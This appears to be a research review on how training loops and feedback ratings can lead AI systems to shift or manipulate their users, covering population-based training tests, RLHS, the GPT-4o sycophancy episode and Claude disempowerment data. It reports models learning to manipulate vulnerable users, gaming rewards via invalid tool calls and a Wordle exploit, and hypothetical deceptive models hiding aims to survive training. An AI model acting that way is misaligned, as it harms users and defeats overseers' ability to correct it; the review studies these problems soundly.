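Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments in which a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is not random at the next step.

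If both numbers normally have mean zero and variance 1, predicting zero for each gives an average loss of 2 per step. Keeping the second prediction just above 0.5 raises the average loss on that number to about 1.25 but reduces the loss on the first to zero, so the total is lower. The learner therefore has an incentive to keep the second prediction there, but stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the predictions in small steps to reduce the current error, moves it back towards zero.

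The second environment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. With a discount factor γ, cooperating gives the higher discounted return whenever γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so each action gets credit only for its immediate reward and the agent should learn to defect. Defection is the intended behaviour in this test, because a cooperating agent would be giving up reward now to improve its own future situation.

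Ordinary gradient descent passed the first test, and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, passed the second. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel (10, 100 or 1,000 in their experiments). At regular intervals it overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. The usual training is the inner loop and the copying is the outer loop. Large populations with frequent copying often failed both tests, although neither the loss nor the rewards had changed. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate, and frequent copying gives its behaviour more chances to spread.

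Failures occurred even when the outer loop copied agents after every step, so a longer view of the rewards can't be the whole explanation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it tends to start in a better situation. For example, if five agents all cooperate, each earns 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 once and the outer loop copies it. At the next step the defector earns −1/2, less than the cooperators, and becomes a candidate for replacement. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with REINFORCE, which adjusted the learners to raise their summed reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

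Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate, failed in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop. The failing agents cooperated most of the time. A steady cooperator earns 1/2 when it first defects, which raises its estimate for defection. If it keeps defecting, it earns −1/2 each time after that, and the estimate falls again. The failing agents' estimates for the two actions stayed close together at about −0.07, whereas agents that learned to defect valued defection at about −0.45 and cooperation at about −0.92. The failures depended on an artificial start in which Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and fixed the initial state as cooperation. Without this start, Q-learning always passed.

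### The news recommender and rotation between environments

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click, and its prediction determined the top article. By design, seeing a topic at the top increased a user's interest in it, and a user's chance of returning depended on how much the top article interested them. Any recommender would therefore shift the mix of users and their interests, so the experiment measured whether an outer loop increased that shift.

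Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners with and without population-based training, which selected learners for prediction accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Selection made accuracy improve faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. Selection increased the shift in users only among learners with accuracy above 60 per cent. Below that level, it produced less shift than ordinary training, which suggests only fairly strong predictors could benefit from changing their users.

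The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment, at every step if necessary. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates then raises the score of whichever rival arrives next instead of its own, so the outer loop no longer tends to select it. Context swapping brought undesired behaviour close to the baseline in both unit tests and eliminated the Q-learning failures. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

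In the news simulation, rotation did not noticeably reduce the shift caused by population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable there because the copies of the site develop different audiences. One copy ends up with an audience for sport and another with one for politics, so a learner that moves between them needs to make different predictions in each. Without population-based training, rotation mainly slowed learning.

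These experiments were the first to show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive for auto-induced shift. Later work mostly studies related effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences respond to what they see. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed those preferences towards one spot, and a shortsighted one did so to a lesser degree. On their measure of unwanted shift, the long-term recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the shortsighted one, which scored 40 per cent worse than a version penalised for shifting users. The measure treats departures from a list of trusted changes as suspect, so it can also penalise harmless changes.

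### Repeated retraining on user data

Developers already retrain models on their own users' reactions at short intervals. Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' responses to its coding model Composer into rewards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. Cursor also reported that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, its model for suggesting edits, and collect data for the next training step.

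If each reward covers one interaction, a gradient step doesn't credit a reply with its effect on next month's users, so it gives the system no incentive to change them. Feedback between users and training can still amplify a habit. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 10 per cent of replies, and flattery earns 0.1 more reward than candour. Each round of training starts from the last round's policy, with optimisation pressure λ = 2. If users stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of flattery by e^0.2, and its share reaches 45 per cent after ten rounds. If users instead get used to flattery, so that the reward gap grows after each round by a fifth of flattery's share at the start of that round, the share reaches 98 per cent after ten rounds, even though training never rewards the chatbot for changing users' tastes.

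New feedback doesn't necessarily correct this, because the people giving it have changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who originally doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would ask for them once he believed in them. If a developer retrains the reward model after that, Bob's feedback may simply confirm his new preference.

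Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, using each new version for the next round of conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead. In a therapy setting where only 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, it learned to recognise them and behaved normally with the rest.

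This is good evidence that a model can learn to influence people when the influence raises a reward within the same conversation. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. Their conversations also lasted only one or two turns and began from prepared situations, so the experiment didn't test the slower loop in which users changed in one round return as a different audience in the next.

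Jackson and colleagues describe a case from actual use in which Composer affected its own training data. Cursor originally discarded interactions in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded attempts brought no negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples. The incentive came from Cursor's data filtering, and ordinary training revealed it without any change in the users.

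### Choosing between model versions

A developer who trains several versions and releases the one with the best usage figures is running an outer loop, even if people do the selecting. Developers usually compare versions with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. OpenAI ran such tests before releasing the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. Jackson and colleagues report that, in an A/B test, an improved Composer 1.5 had 2.28 per cent more edits persist in the codebase and received 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

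Suppose a developer compares K candidates for a language tutor, and some end more lessons on a cliffhanger than others. If cliffhangers and usage roughly follow a joint normal distribution across the candidates, the version with the highest usage will on average exceed a typical candidate's share of cliffhangers by

$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_K$$

Here ρ is the correlation between cliffhangers and usage, σ is the standard deviation of the share of cliffhangers, and m_K is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. This average is 0.56 for two candidates and 1.54 for ten. With a typical share of 10 per cent, a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of ten adds about 1.5 points. If each release starts from the previous winner and the candidates continue to vary by the same amount, the share reaches about 41 per cent after twenty releases,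 or about 21 per cent with two candidates per release.

The calculation assumes that further training doesn't remove the habit between releases, which it might if cliffhangers lowered the ordinary reward. Noisy usage figures would also weaken the correlation. Selection also carries little information, since picking one candidate out of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits, or about 66 bits over twenty releases. This could be enough to amplify a simple habit that already varies between versions, but it is very little for building a complicated strategy from nothing.

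The length of the test determines which later effects count. In the Bob example, the first conspiracy theory lowers the recommender's reward by 100 points and each later one raises it by 100, so influence becomes worthwhile only from the third step. A version that influences Bob this way would lose a comparison after one step but could win a comparison of totals over a longer period. An ordinary A/B test also keeps each user with one version, so that version's results include the benefit of any dependence it creates. Assigning a random version to every conversation would spread that benefit across the competing versions, much as context swapping does. But it would also spread the benefit of teaching someone well, and the developer could no longer see which version had taught them.

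Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this kind of selection with many small learners and frequent copying. We can reasonably infer that a developer's release decisions can act in the same direction, but no comparable experiment shows that these decisions have produced long-term influence on users in a commercial language model.

### Memory across sessions

An agent that keeps notes can carry an effect from one session to the next without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a simulation in which a customer-service agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The agent stored the experience and came to associate refunds with high ratings. In the paper's tests of agents that accumulate memory, the same models showed no unsafe behaviour without that memory.

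*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave models ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and a hidden way to find the solution. In 20 runs each, three models often took several games to discover the trick, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. Two other models never cheated in this setup. *The Memory Trap* (2026) looked at stored experience that involved no misconduct. It tested whether coding agents would reuse a legitimate procedure for repairing tests in cases where the repair hides a real defect, and it reports that such overgeneralisation can arise even from an accurate record.

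In these experiments, an agent's past changes its later inputs, which fits the definition of auto-induced shift. The experiments don't show an agent writing notes in order to earn a higher reward later. Training could reveal an incentive to do this if a developer scored a whole series of sessions together, or repeatedly kept the agents whose memories led to the best results. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that separate transcripts belong to one episode if they share a reward.

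### Routes from short-horizon training to long-horizon behaviour

Some researchers argue that a system could also acquire goals that reach beyond the training episode. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of such arguments, describes a stamp-collecting AI that is rewarded at the end of each day for that day's stamps. An outer loop that copied the best collectors every fifty days would favour those that invest in future stamps. The post suggests that engineers who adjust training settings between runs may act as a weaker loop of the same kind, but says it is unclear whether they select strongly enough to have this effect.

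A system could also learn to pursue long-run effects without an outer loop. A language model might imitate a person with long-term plans. Training might favour "collect stamps" over "collect stamps until midnight" because the goal without a deadline is simpler. If a rating includes the rater's forecast, such as a programmer's guess at how many users a new feature will attract, a system that learns to predict the rating may choose features for their effect on future user numbers. The post also describes possible trades between a system and its later copies, though it notes that training would work against any trade that lowered the immediate reward.

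The most worrying route involves deception. Suppose the collector wants only blue stamps and passes up others, which lowers its reward. If it also cared about getting blue stamps after training ends, it might collect every colour during training to avoid being changed, then pursue blue stamps afterwards. Its reward would rise, so training could favour the longer-term goal. This assumes that the system understands its training well enough to plan around it, and that training can more easily make it care about the future than make it want stamps of every colour.

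Redwood Research places more weight on selection for deployment. Developers discard models that visibly misbehave, so a model that aims to be chosen could outlast one that aims for reward. Redwood imagines an honest test that offers a model control of its own reward in an isolated environment. A model that seeks reward would accept and reveal its aim, while one that seeks deployment would decline. Repeatedly removing the models that fail could leave those that best hide their aims. The argument is conceptual, and Redwood calls it "far from certain" that such models will arise.

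The main reason for doubt is that a single-episode reward doesn't directly favour caring about what comes later. A goal without a deadline may be simpler to state, but a network doesn't have to contain a stated goal. In a comment on *Non-myopia stories*, one reader argues that the stamp collector would mostly repeat behaviour that had earned stamps before, without forecasting anything. Another replies that systems that plan can adapt faster and would do better under selection. The unit tests can't settle this disagreement, because the cooperating agents trained by policy gradients had only one adjustable number, their probability of defecting, so their behaviour benefited the future without any representation of it.

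## Ratings given before the consequences arrive

When someone rates advice before acting on it, the rating includes only a guess about later effects, and the advice itself can distort that guess. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to take down a leaning tree beside the house, and gives the answer five stars before starting the job. The rating partly reflects how clear and friendly the answer was, and partly how well the user expects the job to go. But most of what the user knows about the job comes from the answer. If the chatbot makes tree felling sound easy, the user expects success and gives a higher rating, even though the advice is no better.

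Ordinary forecasting mistakes would matter much less. By the covariance condition, training on such forecasts makes results worse only if they tend to be too optimistic about bad advice, by enough to outweigh the real differences in quality. Reassuring advice about a dangerous job can cause this, because it raises the forecast and also persuades people to take on work they should leave to a professional.

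### Foresight and hindsight values

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this problem into mathematical form. In their model the conversation ends at step k, and the user then acts for N more steps. The user's utility is the discounted sum of rewards in that later period. Let EU(s, z) be the expected utility of a user who starts with the world in state s and with state of mind z. The state of mind includes whatever the user now believes because of the conversation, and it determines how the user acts. Liang and colleagues then define two values, which differ only in where the estimate of s comes from:

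$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(\cdot\mid w)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The variable s includes the condition of the tree trunk. In the foresight value, s comes from the user's belief b, which depends on z and therefore on what the chatbot said. In the hindsight value, s comes from a world model, a separate predictor with its own information w. Reassurance makes the user more likely to start sawing under either definition, but in the hindsight value it doesn't affect whether the trunk is rotten.

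Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) estimates the hindsight value without exposing anyone to a real accident. After the chatbot replies, a real or simulated user makes a decision. A language model then simulates what happens next, and the rater sees this outcome before giving a rating. The rest of the training matches ordinary RLHF.

The simulation has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that ignoring everything after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

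$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to zero steps (N = 0). The guarantee relies on discounting, so it is weak for a developer who cares about next year almost as much as about today.

Hindsight also has a weakness that a good forecast lacks, because a single outcome depends on luck. Suppose travel insurance costs one point, and 2 per cent of travellers without insurance lose 100 points. Uninsured travellers lose two points on average, so an adviser should recommend the insurance. But a rater who compares one insured traveller with one uninsured traveller will usually find the uninsured one slightly better off. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater prefers the insured traveller's outcome in only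 about 28 per cent of these comparisons. A reward model trained on the advice and the raters' choices would therefore learn to favour going without insurance. A simulator can reduce this problem by showing the rater many possible outcomes of the same advice, instead of the single outcome available in real life.

### When a faulty simulator still helps

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes improve training even if the simulator makes mistakes. They say the chatbot has no incentive to distort these mistakes because they are independent of what it told the user. To preserve this independence, they suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Whether this is enough depends on the kind of mistake, as some invented values for the tree example show.

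| Estimate | Hire a tree surgeon | Do it yourself |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average result | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| User's forecast on the spot | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Simulator that is too gloomy about everything | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Simulator that has read a reassuring answer | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Simulator that underestimates falls from ladders | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The pessimistic simulator is wrong about both options by the same amount, so it still ranks the tree surgeon higher. Random errors are also tolerable. If each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, independently of the other, a single comparison puts the options in the right order three times out of four, and more comparisons reduce the doubt.

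A simulator that is given the chatbot's reassurances makes the same mistake as the user. Leaving the conversation out of its prompt solves this, but doesn't help with the last simulator in the table, which never receives the conversation and underestimates how often amateurs fall off ladders. Its error depends on what the user does, which the advice influences. A chatbot trained on its outcomes would learn to encourage people to climb ladders, without needing to deceive them. The proviso must therefore be stricter and require that the errors not favour any of the decisions the advice can bring about.

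A simulator can also have the same errors as the chatbot. If both come from the same language model, and that model wrongly treats a certain way of cutting down a tree as safe, the chatbot will recommend it and the simulator will describe the tree coming down without trouble. Omitting the conversation doesn't prevent this, because the mistake is already in the model's weights.

### Experiments with simulated customers

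Liang and colleagues tested RLHS in three advice settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and a catalogue of online courses. In each conversation the user had to choose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the features, some of which the listing left unspecified, so the user had to ask about them. The user had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and sometimes preferred the lowest price.

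With this set-up, researchers can compute how well the advice served the user, which is called true utility. It is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid. Someone who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 gets 0.8.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small by current standards. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and picked the better of two conversations. For each setting, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and kept 1,200 other examples for testing. In the main version, called partial hindsight, the customer learned only whether the item they had bought met their requirement.

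With immediate ratings, the simulated customers grew more satisfied as training went on, while their true utility fell. After the Llama-2 shop assistant was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, customer satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. Results were similar with DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model. True utility was −0.51 with immediate ratings and 0.18 with hindsight.

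In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Two of the three televisions available could, and the listing for the cheapest didn't specify whether it could. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three could, and the customer bought the cheapest. The chatbot trained with hindsight pointed out the missing information and recommended the cheaper of the two suitable sets.

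Liang and colleagues also replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much weaker model. True utility after PPO training fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, so the method doesn't need a very accurate simulator. But the experiment varied the simulator's accuracy without varying whether its errors depended on the advice or on the customer's decision, so it leaves the proviso largely untested.

### The study with 200 people

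Liang and colleagues tested whether the results hold for human customers by recruiting 200 people online and randomly assigning them to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Participants chose what to ask the chatbot, received an answer generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the item, which the researchers used as a measure of regret.

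| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05, well within the sampling error for groups of about 100 people. A developer comparing the chatbots on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the RLHS version, even though it served customers better. Once people learned the outcome, the average rating of the RLHF version fell by more than a point, while that of the RLHS version hardly changed. Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the RLHS version, but they found no significant correlation for the RLHF version.

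The simulated customer seems to have been a fair stand-in for people in this task. In a separate check with ten scenarios and thirty people per scenario, it preferred the same shop as the human majority every time, and its purchases matched theirs in 95 per cent of cases. Ten scenarios are too few to say much about advice on harder subjects.

Training on shopping conversations also changed the models' behaviour on other tasks. On the TrustLLM benchmark, the original Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44 on tests of hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. RLHF left this almost unchanged at 0.43, and RLHS raised it to 0.50. The share of requests for private information that the model refused fell from 0.62 to 0.58 with RLHF and rose to 0.71 with RLHS. On questions from HaluEval, another test of hallucination, RLHF reduced accuracy from 0.57 to 0.50, while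 RLHS left it about the same. A model that learns to mislead customers about televisions can apparently become somewhat less truthful in general, but the gains and losses are modest and both models are small.

The study's main limitation is that the consequences were simple. Each purchase either met a requirement or didn't, the answer was already in a table, and participants learned it within a study that took about five minutes. A user who follows advice about a divorce may wait years for the outcome and never find out how the alternative would have turned out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages.

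Even in the shop, customers given partial hindsight learned only about the product they bought, not what a better adviser would have recommended. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and the racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain. True utility was 0.81, because the customer had paid $180 too much. Customers who bought nothing learned nothing new before giving their second rating, because they had no purchase to learn about.

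### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, a product with hundreds of millions of users. It released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI writes that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

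The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the flattering reply 0.2 higher. If the primary signal has weight w and the thumbs data has weight 1 − w, the candid reply gets the higher total only when w is above 0.4. Lowering w from 0.5 to 0.35 would therefore make training favour the flattering reply, even though neither signal had changed.

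Before release, OpenAI's update did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block a release over such behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

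A few days before this detailed account, OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

The episode shows that users' approval in a short test can help justify releasing a model that its developer withdraws within days. It is much weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the shift. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It reports no comparison between otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs signal. OpenAI made several changes at once, so the signal may have been the main cause or a minor one.

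The episode also does not isolate the effect of delayed consequences. Users and staff noticed the flattery within days, and a careful reader could have seen it in a transcript. People may click thumbs-up on flattery because they enjoy it, whether or not they have misjudged its later effects. Some of the damage from impulsive decisions would have appeared only later, but OpenAI's accounts contain no measurements of it.

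### Ratings and disempowerment in Claude conversations

Ordinary chatbot use can show how often conversations carry such risks and how users rate those conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could disempower its user, meaning that it could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

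A transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would disempower the user. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for this risk, from none to severe. In a check against human labels, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were off by at most one level.

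Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these, the chatbot might confirm that the user's family was part of a conspiracy. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

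Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the overall average.

Ratings were well below average, however, for conversations with signs that the user had taken a harmful action. In some of these, users had sent a message the chatbot had written for them, often to a partner or relative, and came back to say they regretted it. Ratings in the shopping study similarly dropped after buyers learned what they had bought. The comparison is partly circular, though, because regret was one of the signs the classifier used to identify these cases. Ratings stayed above average where users had come to hold a false belief.

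These figures can't show that training on thumbs ratings would make Claude more disempowering, because they pool conversations that began with different prompts. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns in all subject areas, so subject probably doesn't explain the result, but users with the same kind of question can still differ in many ways. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and the users who give ratings are not a random sample.

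A second experiment in the paper avoids this problem by comparing different replies to the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues generated 3,600 conversations in which a user invites the chatbot to take over a judgement or decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers used a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, to pick the highest-scoring of N replies (best-of-N selection). The company had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Increasing N did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

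This result counts against the idea that preference training always pushes towards disempowerment. The preference model also offered little protection, since stronger selection did not remove the disempowering replies. The prompts were artificial, and the grader was noisy, sometimes judging replies with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A reward based directly on users' clicks might also have different effects from a preference model built for broader aims.

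In the feedback data, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models. But the increase was gradual, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

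### Evidence from later ratings and randomised studies

Few studies have the same person rate the same answer twice. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that does this with users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The extension requests a rating when a conversation concerns one of nine subjects, such as travel, shopping or homework. It requests another if the user later opens an email that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking after a chat about a trip.

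Eight people used the extension for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations. The second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them (p = 0.045). Relevance ratings changed in 54 cases but rose in 18 of them, and the overall difference was not significant. Accuracy ratings also mostly fell when they changed, but the difference was not significant.

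Interviews gave some idea of why ratings changed. One participant had told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's description, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another raised the scores for relevance and accuracy after reading several research papers on the topic. Both had new information when they gave the second rating, which is what hindsight feedback is supposed to capture.

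However, eight people are too few for firm conclusions, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory. They tested five qualities, and the result for trust would not pass a simple correction for five tests, which requires p below 0.01. Homework made up 69 per cent of the conversations. A matching email doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice, and the study had no comparison group that gave a second rating without any new event. Answering repeated surveys may also have made people more critical. One participant said the surveys had drawn attention to how readily the chatbot agreed.

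Randomised trials of chatbots' effects on well-being have so far been mostly disappointing. Sharma and colleagues report that two trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being. Anderson and colleagues add that people in the Luettgau study readily took the chatbot's personal advice, but their well-being did not improve. This lack of benefit does not mean the chatbots did harm, and we can't tell from these results whether a chatbot trained on later outcomes would have done better.

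Work on sycophancy looks more directly at the behaviour that immediate ratings may encourage. According to Sharma and colleagues, a study of real interpersonal conflicts by Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic models made people less willing to repair the relationship. Anderson and colleagues report from the same line of work that such models increased users' dependence on the chatbot. If people also rate these replies highly, training on the ratings would reward replies with harmful later effects. But someone who is less willing to apologise today may still apologise next week, so researchers would need to follow up on what people actually do.

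Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Claude conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance involved users whose other sources of support had collapsed. Heavy use may have weakened that support, or people who had already lost it may have turned to the chatbot; the data don't show which. A direct test of the rating problem would randomly assign people to a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or to one trained on later ratings, and follow both groups for months. The shopping study assigned participants this way but followed them for only a few minutes.

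### Collecting ratings over time

Anderson and colleagues propose asking consenting users how things turned out, days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and train on them only after checking that the answers measure something worthwhile. For research, they recommend established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with questions about the particular decision. They want providers to offer this as at least one optional mode for personal advice, but regard immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding or summarising.

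The main example is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. Replying "They're probably just busy" may be kind and sensible each time, but repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from facing the situation. Ratings of single replies would not reflect this effect.

They describe three training signals, ordered from cheapest to most expensive. The first would score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or consider the other person's view. The second would train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out, and use those predictions as a more frequent reward. The third would compare whole series of conversations by how they ended, preferring those that left users with less regret. The first two need validation against real outcomes, because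 a reply can have all the recommended features and still lead to a bad decision.

The obvious objections are that few people will answer questions about their lives weeks later, that those who do may be unusual, and that the questions are intrusive. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and ask for as little data as possible. But they reply that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which can shape people's lives without anyone checking the results. To limit the intrusion, Gebreegziabher and colleagues tried an extension that stored browsing records on the user's computer and asked permission to share only the records made between a particular conversation and the later email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages.

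Some critics also fear that a chatbot trained for well-being would lecture its users. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the mode themselves, see a short reason whenever the chatbot disagrees with them, and be able to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

Collecting ratings later doesn't solve the problem that Bob and his conspiracy theories illustrated, because the advice may have changed the person giving the rating. In the Claude data, most users who had acted on a false belief still expressed that belief rather than regret. The answer to a factual question, such as whether a user still speaks to a brother whom the chatbot accused of spying, depends less on what the user has come to believe.

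## Automated scores that stop when the task ends

A chatbot can't flatter a program that runs tests, so automated rewards avoid the problem of a chatbot distorting its rater's forecast. But the program runs when the task ends, and its score covers only what has happened by then. Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to add discount codes to its checkout. A unit test enters a code, checks that the total falls by 10 per cent, and returns a reward of 1. The agent earns the same reward whether it wrote the price logic once or copied it into five files. A month later the shop wants gift cards as well. A programmer can extend the single version in an hour, but with the copied version has to change all five files and may miss one.

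*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls a test reward faithful only if passing the tests means achieving what the task intended. A test suite that never tries an expired discount code doesn't meet this standard, but the developer can add the missing case the same day. How much trouble the five copies will cause, however, depends on a future request.

Equal rewards don't shift the balance between the tidy version and the copied one, as with the two equally rated kettles. But training favours whichever style passes more often. Suppose half of an agent's bug fixes are small edits and half are rewrites. If 40 per cent of the small edits and 60 per cent of the rewrites pass their tests, then with unlimited training pressure only passing fixes remain, and 60 per cent of them are rewrites. If rewrites take longer to review, training on the test reward has increased review time, which the reward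 doesn't measure.

A score for a single business decision ends even earlier. A food wholesaler that delivers too few tomatoes to a restaurant loses little that morning, but the restaurant may order less for weeks.

### Agents that extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks set one task and score the result. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead requires agents to build on their own earlier work. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives new requirements and its own previous code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The requirements specify only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent decides how to organise the code. The agent never sees the tests.

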